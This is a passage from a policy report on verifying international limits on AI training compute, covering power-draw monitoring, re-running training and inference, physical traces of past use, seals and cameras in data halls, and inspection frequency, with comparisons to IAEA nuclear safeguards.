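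These results are much better than the classifiers' results on their hardest cases, but Kimpson did not test LoRA mixed with inference, and none of his disguises adapted to the detector. The false-alarm rate would also be a problem at a large site. If every accelerator at the example site had its own monitor and produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would probably have to respond only when many accelerators in the same racks triggered alarms together.

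The method's main weakness is that an operator can corrupt the recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of a separate set of permitted windows scored above it. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 permitted ones, the threshold rose so far that the software missed all of the best-hidden training. The software raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing looked wrong. A test with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault, because the software still flagged more than 99 percent of it. Inspectors should therefore supervise every recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

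They would also need recordings from several days. With only a short recording from one day, the software flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the software flagged all prompt-reading, although it was permitted. A site that serves one model could probably record everything it does, but at a cloud company whose customers start new kinds of jobs every day, the software would raise constant alarms.

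### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training.

In reinforcement learning, a developer who generates ten tokens for each one it trains on uses 77 percent of the computation for generation, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. The developer may run generation on separate racks, where power readings would correctly indicate inference. If the same racks do both generation and training, short training updates appear between long stretches of generation, much like the mixtures that were hardest for the classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only conventional fine-tuning, as did Kimpson, so their accuracy figures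 may not apply to reinforcement learning.

An agreement would have to specify whether the compute used to generate attempts counts towards the training limit. If it doesn't, a reinforcement learning run of 10^26 FLOP with these proportions would count as only 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Network traffic may be a better clue than power use to whether a rack is serving customers or taking part in a reinforcement learning run. A rack that serves customers can use the same weights for weeks, while a rack that generates attempts for a reinforcement learning run needs the updated weights and might receive them many times a day. One copy of a model with 10^12 weights takes up 2 TB. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists communication patterns, along with the number of accelerators and steady peak use, as possible signs of frontier training. An operator could weaken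 this clue by compressing the updates or sending only the weights that had changed most.

### How much hidden work fits within a power reading

Even if inspectors know which jobs ran, they may not know how much other work ran alongside them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could hide without using more electricity than the declared jobs might plausibly need. If meters are the only constraint, the limit is:

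hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a chip could do 100 operations in some period and the operator declares 50. If each declared operation might use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, inspectors have to accept a total of up to 70 units. An operator who ran the declared work efficiently would use only 50 and could use the other 20 for hidden operations. At 0.8 units each, that is enough for 25 hidden operations, a quarter of the chip's capacity.

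The real uncertainty is larger. Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a shorter number format that the chip processes faster. An operator might not be able to reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

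If inspectors could repeat the declared work under the same conditions and measure its energy use, they would have to allow for a much narrower range of energy use. With this and the other restrictions considered, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. At the example site, that would still be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for 19 training runs of 10^25 FLOP each. Repeating and metering the work would therefore help enforce a high cap on training compute, but not a low one.

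### Re-running part of a training run

Shavit's 2023 scheme tests a training transcript, the detailed record of a run, by repeating small parts of it. The steps are:

1. During training, the operator keeps the transcript and each chip stores its fingerprints of the weights.
2. The operator commits to the transcript by sending the inspectors a hash of it.
3. The inspectors match the chips' fingerprints to the transcript, then choose some segments at random.
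4. A computer that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeats the training with the recorded data and settings.
5. The computer compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

The chips' fingerprints connect the transcript to the building. Without them, an operator could present a genuine transcript of training that took place elsewhere and use the inspected accelerators for something forbidden. With today's chips, inspectors would need other evidence that the declared run took place on those racks, such as storage counters and power readings.

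The amount of re-running depends on how often the operator saves the weights. Suppose the week-long job on 100 racks from the scheduler example trained a model with 10^12 weights, at ten seconds per step. If the operator saved a checkpoint every two hours and 13 minutes, one trusted rack would need about nine days to repeat a single segment. With a checkpoint every ten steps, it would need less than three hours. But each checkpoint takes up about 13 TB, so the week's checkpoints would fill 79 petabytes, compared with one petabyte at the longer interval.

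The week contains about 6,050 of the shorter segments. If a tenth were false, inspectors would need about 30 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, and those checks would occupy the trusted rack for three and a half days. If only 1 percent were false, they would need about 295 checks, or 34 days. A trusted cluster of ten racks seems reasonable for a site like this, provided inspectors re-run only the largest jobs.

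Shavit's scheme builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model. The developer keeps intermediate weights and training data, and a verifier repeats selected steps. In 2023 Choi and colleagues added tests of whether the developer had used the declared data. A cheater may still be able to design data or code that passes a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such tricks among unsolved research problems.

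### Why honest repetitions don't match exactly

Two runs of the same training program can give slightly different weights, even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds down each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Accelerators add up billions of numbers, and the order can depend on which accelerator finishes first or how many requests they process together. Each training step starts from the previous result, so small differences can grow.

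If inspectors accept any result within a generous tolerance, a cheater has room to alter the record. It is better for the operator to fix the order of the calculations, or record enough about it for the trusted computer to reproduce it, though this may slow the work a little. Short segments also help, because differences between the original and re-run results have less time to grow.

### Re-running answers to customers

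An operator who wanted to free up accelerators for secret training could generate replies with a small model and record them as output from a large one. Inspectors can test for this by running the recorded prompts through the declared model, with the same settings and random seed, and comparing the new replies with the recorded ones.

Such checks take little computation compared with repeating training. If one in every thousand recorded replies were fake, 3,000 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At 500 tokens per reply, a rack that generates 36,000 tokens a second could repeat them in 42 seconds. A thousandth of the example site's annual capacity is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the checks would be a strong test of the inference records if the replies were of similar length. They would not reveal computation that the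 operator had left out of the records.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace re-running a calculation. This mathematical proof shows that the calculation gave a certain result, and inspectors can check it without learning the private inputs. However, Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that an operator can pass some proofs of inference with little computation by using a model designed for the purpose. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine the model the operator declared.

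### A computer that both sides trust

The operator needs to know that the computer used for re-running won't leak the transcripts, and the inspectors need to know that it won't give false results. Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that both sides can guard physically. Scher and Thiergart propose that the trusted data center report only short answers, such as whether the declared work matched, but they acknowledge that keeping everything else secret could require new hardware or very strict security.

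Baker and colleagues describe two ways to use such a cluster without relying on security features in the AI chips. In one, a network tap copies the data passing between accelerators, and the cluster checks whether it fits the declared work. In the other, the cluster repeats samples of the declared work, while power meters and other sensors help estimate whether all the declared jobs add up to the site's total. Both could work with existing accelerators, although the strongest kind of tap would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. A tap would record past work in far more detail than a power meter.

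Two rival states might not need to agree on a trusted chip if each used its own. In one design, which has not yet been built, the inspectors' tap sends them hashes of the data leaving a group of accelerators, while the operator keeps the data. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can check that it sends only hashes. When the inspectors choose a hash, the operator sends the matching data into a sealed room. Each side has a computer there that repeats the work, and a result leaves the room only if their results match.

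Rounding differences could make two untampered computers produce different results, which could lead to a diplomatic dispute. The parties would have to agree in advance how to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat. The operator might also send data past the tap by hidden radio or through the power lines. Like any check of declared sites, the design would miss a secret data center.

### What inspectors could use now

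Current probes, power meters and classification software already exist, and inspectors could try them at a cooperative site within months. But the tests on real hardware used at most eight GPUs at a time, and no published study has measured a large training run with an outside meter while the operator tried to hide the run. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their facility method on several GPUs with a real meter. Re-running will probably take longer to set up, because engineers still have to build the trusted clusters, according to Baker and colleagues.

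Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who can read the code running on the accelerators don't have to wait for new technology. At the example site, a team could choose 20 racks at random, have an engineer show the program running on each, and compare it with the scheduler entry and several minutes of power readings. The operator would have to expose some of its code, and the team would learn nothing about the previous month. This may still be the most practical test for a first agreement between states that want an answer soon.

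## What a visit can show about past training

A training run that ended last month may have left nothing in the building for inspectors to find. The accelerators' memory holds the model during the run, but loses its contents when someone cuts the power or starts another job. The operator can copy the file of finished weights elsewhere, delete the copy on site, and go back to using the racks to serve customers.

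### Why old uranium is easier to find

Nuclear inspectors look for physical substances, uranium and plutonium, which Baker notes are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with cloth and send the samples to a laboratory in Austria, which can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of either element, according to the IAEA. The method dates from the 1990s, when inspectors wiped the wreckage of a bombed Iraqi facility with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The particles indicated that the facility had operated and what kind of material it had handled.

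Such traces can last for many years. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) discusses Varamin, where the agency believes Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003. Most of the buildings came down in 2004. Inspectors took samples in August 2020, about 17 years after the work stopped, and still found particles of processed uranium.

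Even physical traces can be disputed or destroyed. Iran denies that any nuclear activity took place at Varamin and has since blamed sabotage or other malicious acts for contamination at the locations in question. At another site, Lavisan-Shian, levelling and clean-up in 2003 and 2004 were so extensive that the IAEA saw no verification value in returning. A data center operator could destroy traces of past training without levelling the site.

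### What may remain in a data center

Some equipment and records do keep a history of use. The lifetimes below are typical ones and vary with the equipment and the contracts.

| Possible trace | What it records | How long it lasts | Who could remove it | Does it separate training from other heavy use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and backups | weights, plus the data needed to resume training | until someone deletes them | operator or backup company | yes |
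| Storage wear counters | total data written to each drive | life of the drive | operator, by replacing the drive | weakly |
| Memory-error and retired-page records | faults in an accelerator's memory | often the life of the chip | administrators can clear some records | no |
| Switch counters | data through each port | until a restart or reset | network staff | partly |
| Cooling and maintenance logs | heat removed, repairs, pump hours | months or years | operator, though contractors may have copies | no |
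| Utility meter readings | electricity used in each period | usually years | the utility | no |
| Chip ageing | accumulated stress on transistors | life of the chip | operator, by replacing the chip | no |

A checkpoint is the most direct evidence of past training. The example model's 13 TB checkpoint contains its 2 TB of weights plus data needed for training but not for inference, so inspectors who found one would know that somebody had trained the model. However, an operator that encrypts its drives can make every checkpoint on them unreadable at once by destroying the key. Backups held by another company are harder to remove.

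Storage counters could reveal checkpoints that have since been deleted, but a single training run may add too little to stand out. Suppose 5,000 accelerators at the example site spent 23 days on a run of 10^25 FLOP and saved a checkpoint every two hours and 13 minutes. They would write about 250 checkpoints, or 3.3 petabytes. If the site spread these over 1,000 drives of 30.72 TB each, every drive would receive about 3.3 TB, a tenth of one complete overwrite. For drives that can withstand 1,800 overwrites, that is less than 0.01 percent of their life, too little to notice in a wear percentage. The exact total of data written would show the increase only to someone who knew the total before the run. Other work also adds to that total, and it doesn't record when the data was written.

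Switch counters could reveal more. In the earlier example of ordinary data-parallel training, each rack sent 200 GB/s to other racks, or about 17 petabytes a day. A group of accelerators serving text to customers would exchange about 35 gigabytes a day. An operator who had declared a rack for text inference would struggle to explain a port total in the petabytes. But restarting a switch often resets its counters to zero, and training methods that communicate less would leave a smaller total.

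The memory, cooling and electricity records mostly show how hard the equipment worked. A chip may retire part of its memory because of long use, high temperatures or chance, whatever kind of job it was running. Hourly electricity readings average out the rise and fall in power use between training steps. These records are more useful for checking a claim that equipment stood idle than for identifying what kind of job it ran.

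### Whether ageing could date a chip's use

Electric fields gradually damage a chip's transistors, which then switch more slowly. An operator can't erase this ageing with a command. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it speeds up with higher voltage, higher temperature and a larger share of time under stress. Training and inference that stressed the chip equally would age it in much the same way.

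Research on measuring past use has mostly aimed to catch salvaged chips that dealers sell as new. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, tested SRAM, a type of memory. Each SRAM cell has two opposed circuits, and whichever switches on faster when the power comes on determines whether the cell starts as a 0 or a 1. A cell that has held a 1 for months becomes more likely to start as a 0, so software that keeps the same values in memory leaves an imprint. In accelerated ageing trials on small microcontrollers, the test recognised 72.9 percent of devices after the equivalent of five months' use and 84.1 percent after five years.

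Most of the measurable change came in the first three or four months, so the method would be poor at distinguishing one year of use from two. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) used signal delays instead and correctly identified two benchmark circuits as new or used at every monthly stage up to a year. In one of the circuits, however, more than 40 percent of the year's shift appeared in the first month. *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023) estimated how long devices from real deployments had run, rather than only whether they were new or used.

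No published study appears to have demonstrated such a test on AI accelerators. The SRAM method may work poorly on them, because an accelerator constantly overwrites its working memory, and cells that spend equal time as 0 and 1 show no overall imprint. Two accelerators with the same hours of use could also look different if their voltages were set differently. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a way of choosing voltages that reduced ageing by up to 45.8 percent in one type of transistor.

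A rough test could still help when an operator says that a batch of accelerators has never been unboxed. Suppose a test correctly flagged 72.9 percent of used accelerators and wrongly flagged 27.1 percent of new ones. It would flag about 219 accelerators in a used batch of 300 and about 81 in a new batch of the same size. A single result would not justify an accusation, but the total would show whether the batch was used or new. Appearance is less reliable than such a test. Markings on memory chips can turn yellow after long use, but Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Miners Are Painting GDDR Memory to Make Graphics Cards Look New* describes reports of sellers hiding this with a tint.

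### What a model on site can prove

A trained model found at a site proves that a training run took place somewhere, but not necessarily at that site. The example model's 2 TB of weights would pass through a 400-gigabit port in 40 seconds and fit on one drive, so an operator could quickly load a model trained elsewhere or remove one it had trained on site. A site that only serves customers has to hold finished models, so finding one there is no evidence of a violation.

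Inspectors also cannot work out the size of the training run from the weights alone. They can easily count the weights, but they also need the number of training tokens, which they would have to take from the developer's records. A model's test scores are a poor substitute. Better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computation produces, so a compliant run might produce an unexpectedly strong model (War on the Rocks, 2026).

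*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If all of them matched, a large secret run would be less likely. The check would be useful against a company that needs to sell its models, but a state that wanted a model for its own intelligence service would have no reason to publish it.

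### What a first visit can rule out

On a first visit, inspectors can calculate the most computation the accelerators could have done:

maximum past computation = number of accelerators × time available × operations per second

For the example site over one year, this is 100,800 × 31.5 million seconds × 10^15, or about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. This rules out a larger run at that site during the year, but not a smaller one.

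| Size of training run | Complete runs that would fit in the year | The calculation excludes one only if the site has operated for less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 317 | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 31 | 11.5 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 | 115 days |

Delivery records can lower the maximum. If half the accelerators arrived nine months before the visit and the other half three months before, they would have had an average of six months to run instead of twelve, and the maximum would fall to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The date each accelerator left the production line is a firmer starting point, because the chip could not have computed anything before it was finished.

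Other corrections raise the maximum. It would double if the accelerators could do useful training twice as fast using numbers with fewer bits. Inspectors also have to include accelerators that were removed before the visit. If the site had 20,000 more accelerators for the first six months, the year's maximum would rise by about 10 percent. Inspectors can't detect these removals from a count on the day of the visit unless they also have a complete ledger of deliveries and removals.

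The calculation is most useful for small sites. At the assumed speed, a site with fewer than about 317 accelerators could not complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, though it could contribute to a run shared with other sites. At a large site that has been busy for months, a first visit can hardly establish whether any of the work was training, let alone who ordered it.

### Records in other people's hands

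Records of a building's history also exist outside it. The utility has meter readings, suppliers have delivery and repair records, and customers have invoices. The IAEA's work in South Africa shows how much old records can reveal. The country had secretly built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it accepted full inspections in 1991. The agency had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium its plant had made.

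In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of discussions from an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall that the operators of South Africa's enrichment plant had kept 15 years of detailed records, apparently against their own rules. The FBI and other outside agencies tested samples of the paper and ink and found that their ages matched the dates on the records. According to PNNL, an analyst reconstructed the plant's history and estimated its possible output before he learned what South Africa had declared. Before South Africa admitted to its nuclear weapons program in March 1993, inspectors had already found more enriched uranium than the country's research reactor could explain. By September, the IAEA had concluded that the plant's possible output of highly enriched uranium was consistent with the declaration, according to the Belfer Center.

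In its 1992 report, the IAEA team welcomed the first set of records but did not consider it sufficient. Inspectors also measured waste drums, visited any site they asked to see and questioned people who had run the plant. *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives* (Göttsche, 2024) describes a similar order for reconstructing past production. Investigators first test whether the documents are consistent, then seek independent physical evidence.

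Inspectors at a data center have much less to work with for that last step. South Africa's uranium still existed, so inspectors could compare the amount in the records with the amount in storage. Computation leaves behind no comparable material to measure. The IAEA's analyst also learned to recognise the habits of the South Africans who had filled in the records, and he thought nobody could fake those habits. Software-generated logs have no handwriting or ink, and a program can produce a year of them in an afternoon.

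Independent records would still be strong evidence if a company were cheating without government help. To hide 70 busy racks, it would have to persuade the utility to change its readings, or invent another use for the electricity that matched the records of customers and repair firms. A government could order the utility and local companies to cooperate, but it might not be able to alter records held abroad, such as the chipmaker's repair history.

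Even if every outside record is genuine, most of them show how much computing a site did, but not what it was for. Customers' records come closest to showing that. But if independent customers confirmed that they had used 90 percent of the example site's accelerator-hours to answer prompts, the remaining 10 percent could still have supplied three training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Some customers might also be front companies. The counterargument therefore holds for a site that was nearly idle, or for a fraud that required many unwilling accomplices, but it doesn't show that inspectors could tell what a busy site had been used for.

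People's memories are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose interviewing personnel and creating protected channels for whistleblowers, both of which could start with relatively little preparation. An engineer may remember a training run long after its files are gone, but the value of this evidence depends on how many people knew about the run and whether they would talk.

### Creating evidence before anyone needs it

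Inspectors can reliably check last year's training only if the parties arranged the evidence before the year began. The operator can send inspectors daily hashes of its logs, and suitable chips can save periodic fingerprints of the weights. Shavit notes that inspectors also need a way to check whether the chips ran the required logging software.

A similar difficulty arises in research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts evidence arranged before or during training, which can be strong, with later tests of the model's outputs. A different test does not help if the company being examined still controls the source of the evidence. Evidence arranged in advance, however, requires the company to use compatible methods and keep the necessary files.

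A site that kept only partial logs could too easily hide a forbidden job. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that a site can support a claim that no large forbidden job took place only if it has verifiable records of all or nearly all its significant work. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose has the same requirement.

The operator may worry about what a rival could learn from years of stored records. War on the Rocks warns that even a series of summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that future AI systems may extract more from old data than current ones. This is another reason to leave the records with the operator, which could delete them after an agreed period. That period must be longer than the gap between visits, or the operator could lawfully delete records that nobody had checked.

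On the first visit, inspectors could also record the counters already in the equipment, including the total data written to each drive, the traffic through each switch port, the list of retired memory on each sampled accelerator and the reading on every power meter. They would learn little about the previous year from these readings, but could use them as a baseline for the next. If 1,000 drives had each gained 3.3 TB of writes that no declared job could explain, inspectors could ask the operator to account for them. The comparison would fail if the operator had replaced the drives or reset the counters between visits.

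## Seals and cameras between visits

In its simplest form, the seal on a tray of accelerators is a loop of wire that breaks when someone slides the tray out. If the seal is intact, inspectors can assume that the four accelerators in the tray are the ones their colleagues identified on the last visit. Nuclear inspectors call this assurance continuity of knowledge. Without it, the team at the example site would have to repeat about 100 team-hours of identity checks on every visit, and would still not know what had come and gone between visits.

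### How the IAEA does it

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. The figures for 2022 were similar, at 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras, and the agency monitored 159 facilities remotely that year. The seals go on nuclear material, important plant equipment and the agency's own instruments.

In the older metal seal, a wire passes through a hasp and its ends meet inside a small metal cap. Inspectors remove the seal and send it to headquarters, where staff compare marks inside the cap with an earlier record. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a replacement that inspectors can check on the spot. An electronic seal monitors its own loop, usually an optical fibre, and records when anyone opens it. The agency has installed its newest electronic model at eight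 facilities in four states and finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

Cameras replace inspectors during long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. The IAEA either receives the pictures over a secure link or reviews them during the next inspection. The link also lets the agency spot a failing camera early. Software that picks out relevant images now shortens the review at seven Canadian facilities.

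The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other field systems were more than 99.9 percent reliable, measured as failures per use. A data center would need at least that reliability, because a technician can wheel a tray away in minutes, while moving a cask of spent fuel takes heavy machinery. Putting two independent devices on the same equipment helps, since monitoring can continue if one fails. The agency approved such a system for a fuel store in Brazil.

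Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), studied 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspection as a backup. But their proposed network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with voluntary reports from operators. None of these would show that a tray had left its rack, so an inspectorate would still need devices inside the hall.

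### What the IAEA lost in Iran

When Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. That included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The agency stopped its verification work that day and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A year later, it could not give the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but inspectors could not enter to check what was still there.

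If inspectors regain access, they can measure whatever uranium they find. They will find it harder to establish the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble them, so it cannot tell how many Iran has built.

Inspectors returning to a data center after a similar gap would face both problems. They could recount the accelerators but could not measure what the accelerators had computed, and the example site could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in only 28 hours. Seals alone would not prevent such a run, because a sealed rack can run any program. Meters and logs have to cover how the equipment is used, since seals only preserve inspectors' knowledge of what equipment is there.

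Devices can sometimes keep working when inspectors cannot visit, but only if whoever controls the building leaves them running. The IAEA credits its remote systems with helping to maintain continuity at nuclear facilities in Ukraine during the war.

### How often repairs would break the seals

Accelerators need far more maintenance than spent fuel, so even honest technicians would have to break seals to repair them. Two published rates give a rough range for how often this would happen.

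At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, staff at the example site would open roughly nine trays a week, usually in nine different racks. This estimate is low because it excludes coolant leaks and faulty cables, network cards and power supplies.

Meta's rate of interruptions when training Llama 3 gives a high estimate of about 334 interruptions a week at the example site. If a technician opened a tray after each one, staff would break the seals on about 300 of the 1,400 racks every week. The real number should be lower, since a restart fixes many faults. Newer chips may not be much more reliable. If the 17 hardware failures that Lablup counted on the B200 cluster fell within the 73 days of scheduler records, the rate per accelerator was almost the same as Meta's.

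The next table shows how many seals would survive 13 weeks if faults struck trays at random, assuming that each of the 20 halls has five rows of 14 racks.

| What each seal covers | Seals needed | Intact at 8.7 openings a week | Intact at 334 openings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray | 25,200 | 99.6% | 84% |
| One rack | 1,400 | 92% | 4% |
| One row of 14 racks | 100 | 32% | none |

Sealing whole rows would use many fewer seals than sealing each tray, but one repair would then end continuity for 1,008 accelerators. With tray seals, a repair would end it for far fewer, but this one site would need almost as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023.

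Tray seals would also make the identity checks more effective. At the high repair rate, staff would open about 4,000 trays, holding 16,000 accelerators, in 13 weeks. If inspectors trusted the seals on the other trays, they would know that any missing accelerator had come from one of the opened trays. About 48 random checks there would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,008 accelerators, which would take 300 checks across the whole site. Alternatively, 300 checks in the opened trays would give the same chance of detecting a loss of about 160. At the low repair rate, staff would open only about 113 trays, and inspectors could check every accelerator in them.

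### Repairs without an inspector present

An operator can't leave a rack broken until the next visit, so staff need a way to replace seals themselves, and one option is to let them do it on camera. At the high rate, 13 weeks would produce about 4,300 recorded repairs, or more than 1,400 hours of video if each took 20 minutes. Inspectors could watch a random sample. To remove 1,008 accelerators, the operator would have to empty 252 trays, and a sample of 52 recordings would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those trays.

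Replacing a broken tray looks much the same on video as replacing a working one with a dummy. The recording shows who did the work and when, but inspectors need the removed parts to determine what was taken out.

A replacement log would supply that link. For each repair, staff would record the old and new seal numbers, the tray's position, and the serial numbers of the parts removed and installed. They would put the failed parts in a sealed cage for the inspectors, as the accelerator ledger already requires. At the low replacement rate, the cage would receive about 113 accelerators in 13 weeks. If staff swapped whole trays, it would need room for 113 trays, about as many as six racks hold. Warranty returns would take somewhat longer, but this seems acceptable given that staff could make repairs at any hour.

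The best arrangement is probably to seal the trays, log replacements, keep the removed parts, and use video to settle disputes. Electronic seals would make the log harder to falsify because they record each opening, which should match a repair ticket. An operator could still break a seal and blame a fault that never happened, so inspectors should test some of the accelerators reported as broken.

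### Where to put seals in a data hall

In the next table, the frequencies for rack doors and tray latches come from the two repair rates. The storage cage frequency assumes that every replacement comes from the cage, and the other frequencies are estimates.

| Place | What an intact seal shows | How often ordinary work would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Rack door | nobody has reached the trays through that door | every four weeks to every three years, per rack |
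| Tray latch | the tray has stayed in its slot | every 17 months to every 56 years, per tray |
| Unused network ports | nobody has plugged in a cable | rarely, except when the tray needs repair |
| Cable tray (the channel that carries cables between racks) | nobody has added a cable to that channel | at every cable change, so often in a fully connected hall |
| Storage cage | no spare has entered or left | about nine times a week |
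| Loading dock | nothing has passed through that door | daily at the main dock, almost never at a disused one |

A rack usually has a rear door and removable side panels, so a seal on the front door alone can't show that nobody has opened the rack. The tray latch is a better place for a seal. If the four network ports are on the front of the tray, a single sealed cover could block the unused ports and hold the latch shut. If inspectors had confirmed a limit on the links between racks, port seals would preserve it, although an operator could still lay a cable outside the sealed channels.

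The storage cage is easy to improve. The operator could keep 40 of the cage's 600 spares, about a month's supply at the low rate, in an open cabinet and leave the other 560 under seal. Staff would then break the seal about once a month to restock the cabinet.

Seals would work especially well on unused equipment. If the operator says that a hall is idle, inspectors can seal its circuit breakers in the off position. Ordinary maintenance would rarely disturb those seals, and if the hall has no other power supply, intact seals would show that its accelerators had computed nothing. For accelerators still in boxes, inspectors could use a system like the IAEA's laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a marked area and saves inspectors from sealing each cask of spent fuel. Five facilities in four states had a laser curtain by the end of 2024. The system would not suit a working hall, because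 technicians would trigger it throughout the day.

The main loading dock needs a camera instead of a seal, unless the parties station inspectors at the gate.

### What cameras should watch and what they must not see

Where cameras should go depends on what inspectors want to verify. Cameras at the hall exits, storage cages and docks are enough to check that declared chips stay in the building, which is the main purpose Scher and Thiergart have in mind. The example site might need 40 of them. To notice someone adding a cable or moving a tray between racks, inspectors also need a view of the aisles. Two cameras for each of the 100 rows would bring the total to 240, about a sixth of the number the IAEA maintained worldwide in 2023.

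Cameras must not record screens, keyboards, documents or customers' names on equipment. The operator may also worry about status lights, because their flicker can follow the data passing through a device. Simple measures can address most of these worries. A camera can point along the aisle at tray height, with permanent masks over desks and screens. It can also take one blurred picture every ten seconds, which is far too slow to follow a flickering light but still gives six pictures of a one-minute tray removal. Both sides should approve each camera's view and seal the camera in position.

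Sending the pictures abroad is more sensitive, because they reveal when staff work and how often equipment fails. The operator could instead store them on site in a recorder that both sides have sealed, and send out only a signal that every camera is working and a daily hash, as with the job logs. Inspectors would then not see the pictures until their next visit, so they could not react quickly to a theft.

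### How far to trust an intact seal

An opponent may open a seal and close it again without leaving a mark, replace it with a copy, or get at the equipment some other way. In a vulnerability assessment, specialists try these attacks in a laboratory, then suggest improvements to the seal or to how inspectors examine it. If they fail, that shows only that one team could not defeat the seal with the time and tools it had. A state that controls the building has months between visits and can practise on copies.

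Large numbers of seals give some protection even then. To empty 252 trays secretly, the operator would have to defeat 252 seals without a mistake. Suppose inspectors closely examine 300 of the 25,200 seals, chosen at random. If a close examination exposes half of all defeated seals, the inspectors have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. If it exposes only one in ten, the chance falls to 26 percent. Against a capable state, inspectors should therefore use seals only to supplement random checks of accelerators, including those behind intact seals.

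### Enclosures around the chips

A tamper-evident enclosure acts as a seal over a whole surface. A box around a tray might contain a fine wire mesh or a coating that shows damage if anyone cuts through it. This would protect against an owner who wants to probe a chip for its secret key. A seal on the latch cannot prevent such probing if the owner can reach the chip from another side.

Some proposals go further and have the enclosure destroy the chip when it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart discuss this for a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor it. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They list tamper-proof server enclosures as still to be developed, and warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies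 they reviewed.

Such a box is hard to use in a data center. A tray at the example site gives off about 7.8 kilowatts of heat, so coolant pipes have to pass through the enclosure along with power and network cables, and each opening needs its own protection. Repairs are also harder, because technicians would have to send away the whole enclosed tray to replace one faulty part. If the enclosure destroys chips, false alarms are expensive. If one tray in a thousand had a false alarm each year, the example site would lose about 25 trays a year, or 100 accelerators, worth around $3 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

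For routine inspection, an enclosure that only records tampering seems better than one that destroys the chip, because inspectors need the evidence and can't use a destroyed chip. Destroying the chip makes more sense if an operator could use a stolen key to imitate it before inspectors return to check the enclosure.

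## How often to visit and with how much notice

Seals can't show what the accelerators have computed since the last visit. How soon inspectors need to return depends on how quickly the operator could do something forbidden.

### How long a violation takes

The table divides the size of a training run by the assumed speed of the example site's equipment.

| Size of training run | Whole site | 5 percent of the site | One rack |
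|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 99 seconds | 33 minutes | 39 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 17 minutes | 5.5 hours | 16 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 hours 45 minutes | 55 hours | about 160 days |
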